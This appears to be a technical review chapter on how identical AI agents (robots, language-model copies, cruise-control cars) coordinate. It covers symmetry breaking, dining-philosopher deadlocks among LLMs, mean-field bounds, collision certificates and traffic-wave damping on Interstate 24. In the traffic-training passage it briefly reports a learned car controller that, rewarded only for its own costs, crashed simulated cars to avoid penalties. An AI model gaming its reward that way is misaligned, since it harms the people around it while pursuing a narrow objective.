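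Retuning helps less when every agent needs a different target. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that if N agents draw independently from the same distribution over K targets, the probability that they all pick different ones is at most

$$\prod_{m=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right)$$

With eight targets, two agents choose different targets at most 87.5% of the time, and five agents all choose different targets at most 20.5% of the time. For ten agents with ten targets, the maximum is 0.04%. The same limit applies to language models, with any model and prompt, as long as all agents draw from the same distribution.

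### Labels and priorities

Symmetry breaking is any means by which identical agents in the same situation come to act differently. The simplest is to give each agent a label and a rule that turns labels into actions. Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B, which had to collect eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages. A copy collected a target only if the other copy didn't choose it in the same step. The researchers prompted each copy to divide the targets based on what both copies could see, and to take the part that matched its label.

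When the model's output had no randomness, copies with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Labeling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and labeling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Randomness helped much less, and unlabeled copies never succeeded in more than 12.7% of episodes. Giving each agent its own number also worked almost perfectly in teams of up to five.

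The rule for dividing the targets is as important as the leader and follower labels. In a test without that rule, a leader and a follower completed no episodes when randomness was off. Both copies chose the same target, collided, changed their plans in the same way and collided again. Copies of a coding agent that choose the same branch name have a similar problem.

Copies can't reliably avoid this by predicting each other, even though they are identical. When asked to predict their partner's choice, they were right more than 90% of the time in a game where both had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. In the second case, a copy that predicts its partner's choice switches to another target, but its partner does the same, which makes the prediction wrong.

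Yuan and colleagues also replaced one of the two Qwen copies with a different model, Gemma-4-26B. With five of the six other prompting methods they compared, the mixed pair divided targets better than either two Qwens or two Gemmas, by 5 to 18 percentage points. Since there were always two agents, this is direct evidence that being alike causes part of the failure.

Larger groups need more labels. Ten robots at one doorway, for example, need a complete ranking. If that ranking is fixed, the same robots always wait. PRIMAL3 avoids this by using rising priorities.

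### Sharing random choices before acting

DMM uses randomness, but at an earlier stage. Each robot starts with a random "intent", five numbers for how strongly it favours each of its five possible actions. It sends this intent to up to 12 nearby robots, along with a learned message. The network turns what the robot has received into probabilities for the five actions, and the robot draws one action as a provisional vote. It moves its intent a quarter of the way towards that vote and sends out the new version. After several rounds, each robot takes the action with the highest number in its own intent.

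Unlike in ordinary communication, the messages now contain the results of random draws. If one robot happens to lean towards going, the other can see this and lean towards waiting, which strengthens the first robot's preference in the next round. The pair can settle who goes first before either moves.

In the corridor, DMM trained with four rounds chose a valid joint action 94.8% of the time. Without further training, the same networks reached 83.7% with two rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. Both solutions remained common, so the robots hadn't learned that one side always goes first.

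This behaviour was hard to train. Even late in training, the researchers had to keep replacing most of the robots' votes with the correct action from the demonstration and biasing most of their starting intents toward it. When they phased out this help, valid actions fell back to about 50%, probably because the votes were then too noisy for the network to learn that a neighbour's intent is worth following.

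In principle, any number of robots that can all hear each other could choose which one goes first by exchanging random numbers once and picking the robot with the highest. DMM's networks don't work this way. When the researchers let robots send only their starting intents, the robots performed about as poorly in crowded mazes as when they sent none. But the researchers made this change after training, so a network trained on starting intents alone might do better.

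DMM learned from examples with up to 32 robots. On city maps with 256 robots and no repair step, its best version solved 92% of instances, compared with 81% for LC-MAPF. Part of that lead may come from a final stage of reinforcement learning that LC-MAPF didn't have. But a version of DMM without that stage, with the same basic network and training data as LC-MAPF, also outperformed it in most settings.

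The largest tests used mazes of 2,304 by 2,304 cells and four team sizes, from 131,072 to 1,048,576 robots. DMM solved all 16 instances. These tests used PIBT, the central repair procedure, so they don't show how many conflicts the robots would have resolved on their own. The learned policy also contributed to the result. When shortest-path preferences replaced it, PIBT completed none of the 16 instances, and about 11% of the robots in the largest ones didn't reach their goals.

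Local density helps to explain how training with 32 robots could carry over to a million. The last stage of DMM's training used 32 robots on maps 9 to 13 cells wide, or 0.19 to 0.40 robots per cell. The largest test, with a million robots, had 0.20 per cell, so on average each robot had no more neighbours than in training.

### Learned conventions

A convention is a shared rule that makes agents' choices compatible, such as keeping right. Agents can follow one without labels or messages if their positions already distinguish them. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) taught robots two conventions for corridors one cell wide. A robot shouldn't enter a corridor if another robot inside is coming towards it, and a robot inside shouldn't turn back unless it is stuck.

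Rewards alone did not teach these rules well, because robots learned to take their own shortest paths regardless of others. The researchers therefore marked moves that broke the rules as invalid and trained the network directly to avoid them. They also added an input that marks a corridor entrance when a robot inside is heading towards it. By the end of training, more than 99.5% of the moves the robots chose were valid.

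PRIMAL2 was trained with 8 robots in each world and tested with up to 2,048. In teams of up to 64, throughput was almost the same with and without the conventions. In teams of 128 or more, the conventions increased it by about 10%. Damani and colleagues suggest that in small teams, the loss of freedom to move offsets the benefit of order. A designer who tested only small teams could reasonably have dropped the conventions as useless.

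These conventions don't cover what happens when two robots reach opposite ends of an empty corridor at the same moment. Neither is inside yet, so both may enter. Covering this case would require another rule, such as letting eastbound robots go first.

A convention also has to exist before agents can rely on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game for two language models. The first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points. It can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that the second player sees the animal too. The second player wins 10 points for both by naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for a wrong guess. Since the players have never agreed on what the light means, the safe choice is to remove the wall.

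GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance of itself, the rate fell to about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. The model acted as if the copies shared a convention when they did not. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and could coordinate with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, though newer, did worse than GPT-5.2 in the original game, removing the wall far less often.

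### Language models as dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem, which dates from Edsger Dijkstra's work in 1965, is a standard example of deadlock in computing. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time, everyone holds one fork and nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five copies of the same language model. At each step, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, put its forks down or wait. A game counted as deadlocked if all the forks were ever taken with no agent holding two, even if the agents could still have escaped by putting a fork down. Games that ran out of time also counted as deadlocked. The table gives the results for games without communication.

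| Agents | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |

When agents acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than agents that moved at random. With only 20 to 30 games per result, though, GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance. Taking turns solved the problem for GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini, because each agent could see what the previous one had done. Claude still had failures in the turn-taking version, but these happened because its agents waited too often and the games ran out of time.

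The effect of communication depended on how long the agents could talk. One round of messages before each move left Gemini's deadlock rate almost unchanged at 86.7%. Llama's rose to 93.3%, though the increase may be due to chance. With three rounds, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 games, and with five it had one. The researchers think one round is too short for the agents to agree on who should do what. This resembles the corridor, where letting each robot respond to the other's provisional choice before acting helped.

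A paragraph in the prompt worked just as well. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered Gemini agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left, and no game deadlocked. Telling the agents to wait a turn or two at random also prevented deadlock, but they ate fewer than half as many meals as with the numbering rule. That rule shared the meals less evenly, though.

A prompt to think about what the neighbours would do, with a suggestion to wait if everyone was likely to grab at once, reduced deadlock to 5%. The suggestion may have helped the agents more than predicting their neighbours did, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the poor results that Yuan and colleagues got from prediction.

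Doubling the group from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%. The researchers tested only these two models at that size, but the drop is plausible because this kind of deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, so a single exception prevents it. If each agent independently followed the common pattern 80% of the time, all five would do so in 33% of cases and all ten in only 11%. But at a doorway, any two agents that go at once collide, so each additional copy makes a collision more likely.

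## Policies built for any team size: training methods and mathematical guarantees

In the object-collection experiment described earlier, Takahagi and colleagues at Waseda University copied one policy from a team of four onto every agent in teams of three to eight. Each agent's instruction sets its working area to either the whole 49-by-25-cell grid or one half of it. The agent gains a point for every object it collects there and loses a point for every collision.

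| Team size | Reward of team trained at that size | Its training episodes | Reward of copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 10,000 | 116.1 | +12.56% |
| 4 | 141.5 | 30,000 | 131.5 | −7.07% |
| 5 | 145.6 | 50,000 | 140.3 | −3.60% |

The policies that the researchers copied had trained for 30,000 episodes, and the table averages the results across the four choices of policy to copy. At size four, where only the copying differs, copying reduced the reward by 7.07%. The copies collected 6.73% fewer objects, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Maps from a sample run suggest that the copies did worse because they lost a division of labour that the instructions didn't mention. Three agents had instructions to work in the left half of the grid. The separately trained agents each favoured a different part of that half, while the copies all ranged over the whole of it.

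The 3.60% shortfall at size five is harder to interpret because it combines the loss from copying with the effect of the fifth agent. It is smaller than the loss from copying alone at size four, probably because the five-agent comparison team, trained from scratch, was not as good. When the researchers started five agents from the best copied policy and continued training, the reward peaked at 161.4, or 10.9% above the comparison team's. The copies without this extra training fell 13% short of that peak. At size three, the comparison team had only a third of the copies' training. It collected as many objects as the copies did, and the researchers think the copies scored higher because they had learned to avoid collisions better.

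The choice of source agent also matters, since copies of the best policy beat the trained team at all three sizes. A designer cannot tell from the four-agent training which policy that is, so they would have to copy each candidate and test it.

For teams of six and eight, the researchers had only maps of where the agents collected objects, because comparison teams would have needed a great deal of training. Each agent can receive one of five instructions, so four agents have 625 possible combinations and eight have 390,625. The researchers calculate that a team of eight would need about 6.8 million episodes for a 99% chance of meeting every combination. The maps show that agents free to work anywhere moved to the half that the others neglected.

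### Training on many team sizes

The Waseda policies were trained with only one team size, and an obvious remedy is to vary it. In the 2020 pursuit study, Hsu and colleagues randomly chose one to four pursuers and one to four targets for each training episode. They tested with as many as 1,000 pursuers, 250 times the largest training team, on a map enlarged to keep the density constant.

The policy slightly outperformed a simple rule of following the nearest target when the numbers stayed within the training range, but its performance declined beyond that range. Masking all but the four nearest targets solved most of the problem. Pursuers in this study observe only targets, not each other, so a pursuer in a team of 1,000 has no direct sign that the team is large.

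A policy trained with one to 20 pursuers and one to 20 targets performed poorly even within that range, and did worse than the masked policy trained with one to four of each. The wider range has 400 combinations of pursuers and targets instead of 16, and the researchers concluded that training had converged on a poor solution. Varying the team size therefore works only if the learning algorithm can find a good policy across the different sizes.

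Newer work suggests that larger networks can handle a wider range of tasks. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on recordings of teams in four simulated environments. Within each environment, the tasks differed in the number of agents and in other features, such as the layout of warehouse shelves. Averaged over the environments, networks trained on several tasks scored 3.2 times as high on unseen tasks as networks trained on one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 in a foraging game to 5.4 in the warehouse. In the warehouse, more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but barely improved it on new ones, while larger networks improved performance on both.

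The tasks varied in several ways at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from varying the number of agents. These networks also control the whole team centrally, choosing the agents' actions one after another. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, which avoids the problem of two robots in a corridor choosing separately.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly a policy can do on a new task:

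$$\text{shortfall on the new task}\;\le\;\varepsilon+2Ld$$

The shortfall on a task is the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score. On the right, ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L is the most that any policy's score can change per unit of distance. The factor of two arises because, between the nearest training task and the new one, the trained policy's score can fall by up to Ld and the best possible score can rise by up to Ld.

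The bound is useful only if similar tasks have similar scores, and the researchers note that this can fail when the structure changes abruptly. Adding a robot can be such a change. A robot alone in a narrow corridor always succeeds by driving straight ahead, but if a second robot with the same policy enters from the other end, neither gets through. The two tasks differ by only one robot, yet the score drops from its maximum to zero. Any distance or L that allows for this drop makes the bound too loose to be useful.

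### Growing the team in stages

Another approach is to start with a small team, where learning is easier, and enlarge it as the agents improve. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) combined this with evolutionary selection and reported better performance and more stable training than the methods they compared it with.

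The retrained Waseda team is a simple case of the same idea, and it can be compared fairly with a team trained from scratch. Its five agents reached their peak reward of 161.4 after 20,000 episodes of retraining, on top of the 30,000 that the original four-agent team needed. Five agents trained from scratch for the same total of 50,000 episodes scored 145.6. Part of the retrained team's advantage may come from starting with the best of four policies. Extending the retraining to 50,000 episodes reduced the reward to 150.0, which Takahagi and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

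That experiment tested the team only at its final training size. In *PC3D*, Akman and Kucharski (2026) increased team size in stages to prepare agents for sizes they never met in training. In two of the three tasks, training teams grew to eight agents, and the tests used nine and ten. In the third, training teams grew to six, and the tests used seven and eight.

PC3D is a method for agents that have only local observations and so lack information about what kind of team they are in. During training, a central network compresses every agent's observations into a few summary vectors, then uses these to compute a separate summary for each agent. Each agent learns to predict its own summary from what it has observed so far. In deployment, the agent uses this prediction without the central network.

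In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the score is the negative of the total distance to the landmarks, minus a penalty for collisions. With nine and ten agents, PC3D scored −79.2 and the standard method it builds on scored −86.1. PC3D scored −80.7 without the training to predict summaries, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. In a warehouse task, PC3D's average return was 7.7 and the next-best method's was 6.2, but each method's results varied by about 3 between training runs.

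Every method in this comparison went through the same stages, so the results don't show what the stages contributed. The largest teams tested had ten agents, only slightly more than the training maximum of eight. The comparison also included no teams trained with nine or ten agents, so the results show that PC3D lost less performance than the other methods but not how much it lost.

### One network, several behaviours

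Varying the team size does nothing about the other source of trouble, which is that all the agents follow the same rule. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. All agents share one policy, and the hypernetwork gives each agent a small adjustment to the policy's last layer:

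$$z_m=W\phi(o)+\alpha D_mC_m\phi(o)$$

Here φ(o) is what the earlier layers compute from the agent's observation o, and W is the shared last layer. The small matrices $C_m$ and $D_m$ come from the hypernetwork and define behaviour m. The factor α scales the adjustments so that the average difference between behaviours matches a target the designer sets. Without it, the adjustments could shrink during training until all agents behaved alike again.

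The hypernetwork runs at the start and then only when an event changes what the team should do, such as a door opening, a target coming into view or an agent dropping out. Behaviours aren't tied to particular agents, so an agent can hold a door open one moment and go through it the next. A new agent receives a behaviour in the same way as the others, so the design suits teams of any size.

One test task is a larger version of the corridor problem. All agents start in the centre of an arena with a full view of several goals, and they fail if they all go to the same one. The full system completed 98.0% of it. Completion fell to 85.6% when the hypernetwork ran only once, at the start, and to 90.6% without the diversity target. Agents with an ordinary shared policy and no adjustments did very badly.

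Completion was at least 95% across four tasks, and it stayed stable when the researchers changed the number of agents, both within and beyond the training range. But the teams are small, with only three players in the football task, for example. The hypernetwork also needs every agent's observations each time an event occurs, so the agents act independently only between events. With 1,000 robots, each event would mean collecting 1,000 observations before any robot could change its behaviour.

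### Mean-field guarantees, step by step

A mean-field approximation describes a large group by the fraction of agents in each state instead of following each individual. Mathematicians can bound its error for every team size, whereas tests cover only the sizes someone has tried. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) traces the idea to statistical physics and the study of large systems of identical particles. Researchers also apply it to groups of language models.

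The argument begins with exchangeable agents, meaning that swapping any two changes nothing that matters. Shared weights help because all agents then follow the same rule, but they must also have the same abilities and the same effect on the others.

If agents are exchangeable, only the number of agents in each state matters. With 100 robots in three rooms, there are about $5\times10^{47}$ ways to assign robots to rooms but only 5,151 possible combinations of room counts. The mean-field approximation also assumes that an agent's reward and next state depend on the other agents only through the fraction in each state. *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* (2022) describes such a population as homogeneous and weakly interacting.

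The next step uses the law of large numbers. Let each of N robots independently go left with probability p. The fraction that goes left is p on average, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With p = 1/2, this is about 0.18 for 8 robots and 0.016 for 1,000. Typically, between a third and two thirds of the small group go left, compared with 48% to 52% of the large one. In an infinite group the fraction would be exactly one half, so a designer could plan for one representative robot, because the crowd's behaviour would be known.

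A real group deviates from this ideal at every step. *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) bounds the deviation in a single step. If N agents each choose among k actions, the absolute differences between the actual and predicted fractions of agents taking each action sum to at most $\sqrt{k/N}$ on average. For five actions, this bound is 0.79 with 8 agents and 0.07 with 1,000.

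These deviations carry over, because the fractions at one step influence what the agents do at the next. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) contains a theorem that limits the total effect. Let $u_N$ be the average long-run reward per agent in a group of N, and let v be the reward in the infinite group under the same policy and with the same starting fractions. Then

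$$|u_N-v|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt N}$$

where C doesn't depend on N. Halving the maximum error takes four times as many agents.

For a policy that moves from a training group of n to a deployment group of N, both groups are close to the same infinite group, so they can't be far from each other:

$$|u_n-u_N|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}$$

For a policy trained with 8 agents and deployed with 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.39C, of which 0.35C comes from the training group. Training with 100 agents instead would reduce the total to 0.13C. When these assumptions hold, the small training group is the main source of uncertainty, and making the deployment group even larger hardly changes the total. With only 8 agents, the fractions swing widely at random during training, and the policy may learn to react to these swings even though they almost disappear in a group of 1,000.

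The theorem has a strict condition, which keeps errors from growing faster than the discount on future rewards shrinks them:

$$\gamma(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)<1$$

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. $L_P$ measures how strongly the agents' next states respond to a change in the fractions, and $L_\Pi$ measures how strongly their policy responds. With γ = 0.99, the value Büchi and colleagues used for most of their training, the product of the two brackets must stay below about 1.0101, which requires that the agents hardly react to one another. The approximation can still be accurate when this condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

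The bound also applies only to the average reward. Like the arrival rate in path finding, that average can stay high even as more teams have at least one stranded robot.

### How the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that each agent has little influence on the group. In a task that Büchi and colleagues designed, one agent has to stand on a pressure plate to hold a door open for its teammates. If a thousand agents depended on that door, the one on the plate would be 0.1% of the group, and stepping off would change the fractions by almost nothing but stop everyone who had not yet gone through.

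*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2021) extends the approximation to groups with several classes of agents, with an error that depends on the size of each class. The approximation is therefore more accurate for a warehouse with 500 carriers and 500 lifters than for one with 999 carriers and a single gatekeeper. According to the paper, agents often interact only with their neighbours, in which case exchangeability may hold only locally. For example, swapping two path-finding robots at opposite ends of a map would change which robots are in each other's way.

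Using fractions also requires capacity to grow with the group. Ten percent of the robots at a loading dock means one robot in a team of ten and 100 in a team of 1,000. The approximation treats these as the same situation, which is reasonable only if the larger warehouse has 100 times as many docks. It therefore suits groups that grow at constant density much better than groups that become more crowded.

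Rewards must also be smooth, so that a small change in the fractions makes only a small change in the reward. Suppose a team earns 1 if no more than half of its robots take the left-hand route and 0 otherwise, and each robot goes left with probability 1/2. In an infinite group, exactly half go left and the reward is 1. A team of 8 robots earns the reward 64% of the time and a team of 1,000 earns it 51% of the time, and the figure approaches 50% as the team grows. The infinite-group prediction therefore gets worse for larger teams, even though the fraction going left becomes more predictable.

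A safety margin solves this problem in large groups. If each robot goes left with probability 0.45, a team of 1,000 exceeds the limit less than 0.1% of the time, while a team of 8 exceeds it 26% of the time. A designer who tested the margin only in a small team would greatly underestimate how well it works in a large one.

Finally, the agents' randomness has to be independent. Suppose all robots receive the same radio signal, which is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and follow it. The fraction going left is then always 0 or 1. Its standard deviation is 0.5 whether there are 8 robots or 1,000, so adding robots doesn't make the group more predictable. Weaker correlations between agents have a smaller effect, but still leave some variation that adding agents can't average out.

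Carmona and Laurière call such shared influences common noise and show how to include them in the theory. Instead of a single forecast, the designer has to work with the fractions that are likely given the shared signal. In the radio example, a planner can predict the group perfectly with the signal but not at all without it. Copies with shared weights can still act independently if each makes its own random draws and has its own observations, but copies of a deterministic policy that all react to the same broadcast violate independence.

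### A collision guarantee for any number of robots

Mean-field bounds allow individual agents to do badly as long as the average is good, which is not enough if a single collision can destroy a drone. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, prove a safety result that applies to every agent in a group of any size. It uses a control barrier function, a number h that a robot computes from its own state and its surroundings. States with h below zero include every collision. The robots must always move so that

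$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The theorem also allows a more general function of h.) The value may fall, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to fall. A robot that starts with a positive value can therefore never reach a negative one.

In the graph version, h depends only on objects within the robot's sensing radius. Robots that haven't collided are at least two body radii apart, so only a limited number fit within that range, whether the team has 8 members or 1,000. The definition also requires a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the edge of the range, so h doesn't jump when robots enter or leave it. These properties make safety a local condition. If the condition holds for every robot, and h is non-negative for all of them at the start, no robot ever collides with another or with an obstacle.

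The theorem assumes a valid h. In practice, Zhang and colleagues train one neural network to act as h and another to control the robots. Training penalises violations of the condition in sampled situations. Even when the samples contain no violations, others may exist elsewhere, so the researchers call the learned function a candidate. The guarantee for any team size holds exactly for a true barrier function, but it doesn't automatically extend to a trained network.

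In tests without obstacles, the researchers trained with 8 agents and tested with more than 1,000. In tests with obstacles, they trained with 8 obstacles and tested with up to 128. With 1,024 agents, GCBF+ outperformed leading reinforcement-learning methods by up to 40%. Its success rate exceeded 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments, compared with about 20% for an earlier version of the method. In complex environments with agents that are harder to control, such as simulated drones, its success rate was over 55%, up from less than 10%. The method clearly works with far more agents than it was trained with, but success rates like the last one are far from a guarantee.

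Even a perfect certificate would only rule out collisions. Two robots that stop face to face in a corridor satisfy the condition forever, because h stays positive while they stand still. To make robots reach their goals, the method starts from a simple controller that drives each robot straight toward its goal, then finds the smallest change to the controller's commands that keeps all robots safe. The network learns to imitate the result. This works in open space, where a small detour is usually enough. In the corridor, the simple controller pushes both robots forward, the safety condition holds both back, and nothing makes either one reverse. The earlier version of the method, which switched between a controller for reaching goals and one for safety, deadlocked in some situations.

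The certificate also depends on the neighbours' behaviour, because the rate $\dot h$ includes their movements as well as the robot's own. A robot can keep to its part of the condition only if the others keep to theirs. This is easier to check when every robot has the same controller, because there is only one to examine. If a robot with different software joins the group, someone has to check its movements too before the guarantee applies.

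## Fleets of cars running the same software

On a public road, most of the drivers around a car are people, whom a fleet's owner can't inspect or retrain. Cars running the same controller may be scattered thinly among them or follow each other in a line, where a flaw too small to notice in one car can grow into a traffic jam.

### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind. Suppose the first driver briefly slows by 1 mph. The next car slows too, by more or less than 1 mph depending on its controller. If every car multiplies the dip by the same factor g, the Nth car behind slows by

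$$A_N=g^N A_0$$

where $A_0$ is the first driver's dip. With g = 0.95, less than 1% of the dip is left at the hundredth car. With g = 1.05, so that each controller amplifies the change by 5%, the dip is about 10% larger after two cars and about 130 times larger after a hundred. No car can slow by 130 mph, so the formula stops applying once somebody comes to a halt. In traffic moving at 60 mph, that happens at about the 84th car.

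A test with a few copies would easily miss this flaw. After three cars the dip is only 16% larger, which is hard to tell from the effects of hills and sensor errors. Measuring local density wouldn't reveal the flaw either, since every car has one car ahead of it whether the line has three cars or a hundred. Mean-field theory doesn't help, because each car reacts to one neighbour and not to the group average.

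The disturbance grows mainly because the line is long, but using identical controllers makes it grow more. A controller amplifies some rhythms of speeding up and slowing down more than others, and identical controllers all amplify the same rhythm most. Suppose two designs alternate along the line, and each amplifies its own worst rhythm by 5% and shrinks the other's by 2%. A pair then multiplies either rhythm by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and a hundred cars multiply it by about 4, compared with 130 if they were identical. Mixing designs slows the growth but doesn't stop it. A hundred identical cars would do better if their controller damped every rhythm.

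### Commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, or ACC, keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it down for slower cars ahead. Engineers design these systems by hand, usually around a constant time gap, so the distance to the car ahead grows in proportion to speed. Such a rule can be string stable if the time gap is long compared with the car's delay in responding. If the gap is too short, the car brakes late, gets too close and has to brake harder than the car ahead did.

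For *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven car models on the road and found that all seven amplified disturbances. In a line of cars of the same make, model and year, a 6 mph slowdown grew to one of 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, compared human drivers with ACC cars in a longer line. In their experiment in Hefei, China, 25 people drove in a line, and small speed changes died out along it. Nobody has a comparable recording of a long line of ACC cars, so the researchers simulated one with a model fitted to Gunter and colleagues' measurements. The simulated cars amplified small variations in the leader's speed into six bands of stop-and-go traffic. Across the modelled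 scenarios, this amplification was associated with 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel use.

The researchers attribute this to people not keeping a constant time gap. Above a certain speed, the more cautious drivers leave much more room than a constant gap would require, and the extra distance absorbs a slowdown before it reaches the next car. Data from 22 production adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems show no such increase in the time gap.

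Zhou and colleagues also associate the fragility with uniformity itself. Their comparison can't establish this, because the human drivers varied and also followed a different rule from the ACC cars. Testing a line of different ACC models, or of identical copies of a human-like rule, would separate the two explanations. The measured tests suggest that the rule is the main cause, since each model amplified disturbances when a single car followed another.

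It is also doubtful that human drivers damp disturbances in general. The main example shows one selected run at about 24 mph. People drive most of the cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which has stop-and-go traffic every day. In experiments on circular tracks, human drivers have repeatedly produced waves with no obstacle present. Damping may be harder on a circular track, because a disturbance that leaves the last car returns to the first.

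### One learning car in training, about a hundred on the interstate

The CIRCLES research consortium tried to damp these waves on Interstate 24 in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned controller that ran on most of the cars.

The controller sets the maximum speed and following gap of the car's own adaptive cruise control, which then accelerates and brakes. The gap has three levels of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Because a driver could choose both settings by hand, the team was able to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few specially equipped ones, and the manufacturer's safety functions stayed in place.

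The network's inputs include the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current settings and whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that vehicle. The network also receives a target speed from a central server called the Speed Planner, which estimates traffic further down the road from commercial data. Those data are about three minutes old and average over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. The cars don't send each other any information. Below 60 mph, a second network takes over. It also receives target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead. The team used two networks because the low-speed one drove too slowly on an open road, cutting traffic speed by more than a quarter in simulation.

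Training included only one learning car. It drove behind a simulated vehicle that replayed a real drive on Interstate 24, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The team chose a driving model for these drivers that amplified disturbances, which gave the learning car something to correct.

The reward mattered as much as the set-up. When it covered only the learning car's own fuel use and acceleration, the simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. A revised reward sometimes saved fuel for the learning car, but not for the traffic as a whole. The team then rewarded low average fuel use across the learning car and the 24 drivers behind it, and the crashes stopped. The car learned to account for its effect on a group even though it trained without any other copies.

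That group is also the right size for the problem. If each of the 24 human drivers amplifies a disturbance by 5%, together they multiply it by 3.2, so the learning car has to remove about 69% of it to return it to its original size. With one learning car in every ten vehicles, each has to remove only 36%. In this case, adding copies reduces how much each one has to remove, as long as they damp disturbances at all.

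Simulations with several copies support this. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier controller that set the acceleration directly and was also trained with one learning car and 24 simulated drivers. They put 8 or 20 copies among 200 vehicles on a single lane. On the recording with the most stop-and-go driving, 8 copies raised the fuel economy of all the traffic by 20%, and 20 copies raised it by 29%. When vehicles could change lanes, the gains were 15% and 19%, probably because drivers moved into the gaps the controlled cars opened.

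The extra 12 copies added less than the first 8 did, because each controlled car smooths the traffic reaching the next one and leaves it less to do. The results show no sign that copies interfered with each other. However, at least nine human-driven vehicles separated any two copies, so the tests are weak evidence about how a line made up only of copies would behave. Lichtlé and colleagues list training with several learning cars as future work that could make the controller more robust to interactions between copies.

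### What the field test could measure

The team tested the controller on small groups first and then on most of the fleet. On Monday, more than 80 cars drove with their ordinary ACC while five tried the learned controller. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday. Jang and colleagues count 100 on Friday, but the actual number was probably a little lower, since *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the fleet of 100 as heterogeneous, and one of the cars ran a hand-designed controller.

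An array of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the interstate recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. The fleet accounted for about 1% of the data points. Its share of westbound traffic at the busiest time must have been higher, because the recordings cover both directions and the controller worked only westbound. Even so, the copies were thinly spread, and most would have been following human drivers, as in training.

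To look for an effect on traffic, the researchers grouped the other vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Vehicles close behind one had less variable speeds and burned less fuel per second than vehicles further back. The researchers couldn't measure the effect directly, because they couldn't observe the same morning without the controlled cars. They couldn't compare different mornings either, because traffic varies too much from day to day and the only day without the main fleet had bad weather.

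Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and slower vehicles usually burn less fuel per second even if they use no less per mile. Heavy traffic also packs vehicles together, so a vehicle in a jam is more likely to have a controlled car just ahead of it, even if that car does nothing to smooth traffic.

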